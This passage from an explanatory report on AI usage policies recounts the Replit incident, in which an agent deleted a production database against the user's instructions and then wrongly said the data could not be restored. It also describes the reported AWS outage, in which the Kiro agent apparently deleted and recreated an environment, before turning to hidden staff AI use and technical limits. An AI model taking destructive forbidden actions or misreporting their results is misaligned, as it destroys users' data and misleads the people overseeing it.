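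The agent then incorrectly reported that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he recovered it, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also generated the explanation that it had "panicked". This is not evidence of what caused the deletion, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything.

In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases, where the agent works, from production ones. It also improved its system for restoring data and developed a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change the software.

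Lemkin's instructions were in effect a usage policy that the agent had received directly. The agent could break it because it still had access to the production database. Separating the databases removes that access, so it should prevent this type of deletion whether or not an agent follows instructions. It would not protect a user who later gives an agent access to production on purpose. Masad's posts announced the changes but did not measure how many deletions they prevented.

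### The AWS disruption

In December 2025, a disruption affected Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that it lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use. According to The Standard's summary, the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Amazon has not published its internal report. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

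Amazon rejected this account in a public statement and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of access rights. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon described the event as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false.

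The two accounts of the December event can both be partly true, since Kiro may have chosen a destructive action and the engineer's role may have allowed it to carry it out. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the role had broader permissions than expected. In its public statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted anything. Whether a person could have made the same mistake matters less to an operator than whether an agent makes it more often than a person, and neither account compares how often each does.

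Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This puts a second person between an agent and the live system, but according to The Stack, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. Approval fatigue could weaken the check if reviewers approve nearly everything, though narrower permissions would still limit the damage.

Both incidents involved software and data that engineers could restore. An AI agent that ignored an instruction at a power station could damage a generator, which can't be restored from a backup. The earlier Cloudflare and Waymo failures affected the public more directly, but neither company attributed its failure to someone breaking an AI usage policy.

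### Whether bans drive AI use out of sight

Critics of bans argue that staff keep using AI but hide it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI under a ban, including three who used it on personal laptops. They worried that they would otherwise be slower than their colleagues or unable to keep up in meetings. One person with some authority over other staff had "turned a blind eye" to use that seemed responsible. The interviews help explain why people hide their use, but the study was small and its participants had unusually strong reasons to use AI, so it doesn't show how common hidden use is.

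Hidden use is a particular problem for an infrastructure operator because a technician who gets a wrong answer from a forbidden chatbot has a reason not to report it. The next technician may then get the same wrong answer.

The ICML reviewers disagreed about what to do when a rule is hard to enforce. Some preferred a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. Others thought unenforceable rules mainly punish honest people. Many suggested holding reviewers responsible for the quality of their work instead. Another recurring proposal was an approved language model that logs its use.

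Holding people responsible after a mistake is a weak safeguard for a control system, where the first mistake may injure someone. The case for strict limits is much stronger there. The objection about secrecy is also weaker, because the operator can enforce the limit technically. If data can only flow out of the control network, an AI agent on the office network can't change a generator's setpoint. In the example at the start of this section, a technical limit that covered half of the 40 incidents would prevent 20 instead of 12, because it wouldn't depend on anyone knowing or following a rule.

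The limit still doesn't stop an engineer from asking a chatbot on a phone for a setpoint and typing it in. A ban is worth having because the possible harm is so great, but it relies on the engineer's cooperation, so the equipment still needs independent limits. Staff should also be able to report a bad answer from an unapproved tool without automatic punishment.

For office work, providing an approved tool that is good enough to use seems more promising than a ban, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. Kim and Deng's team cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved. In Gillespie's survey, 70% of employees who used AI relied on free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so some used both. An operator that provides an approved tool should check whether staff switch to it, for example by comparing the tool's logs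 with network traffic to public chatbots.
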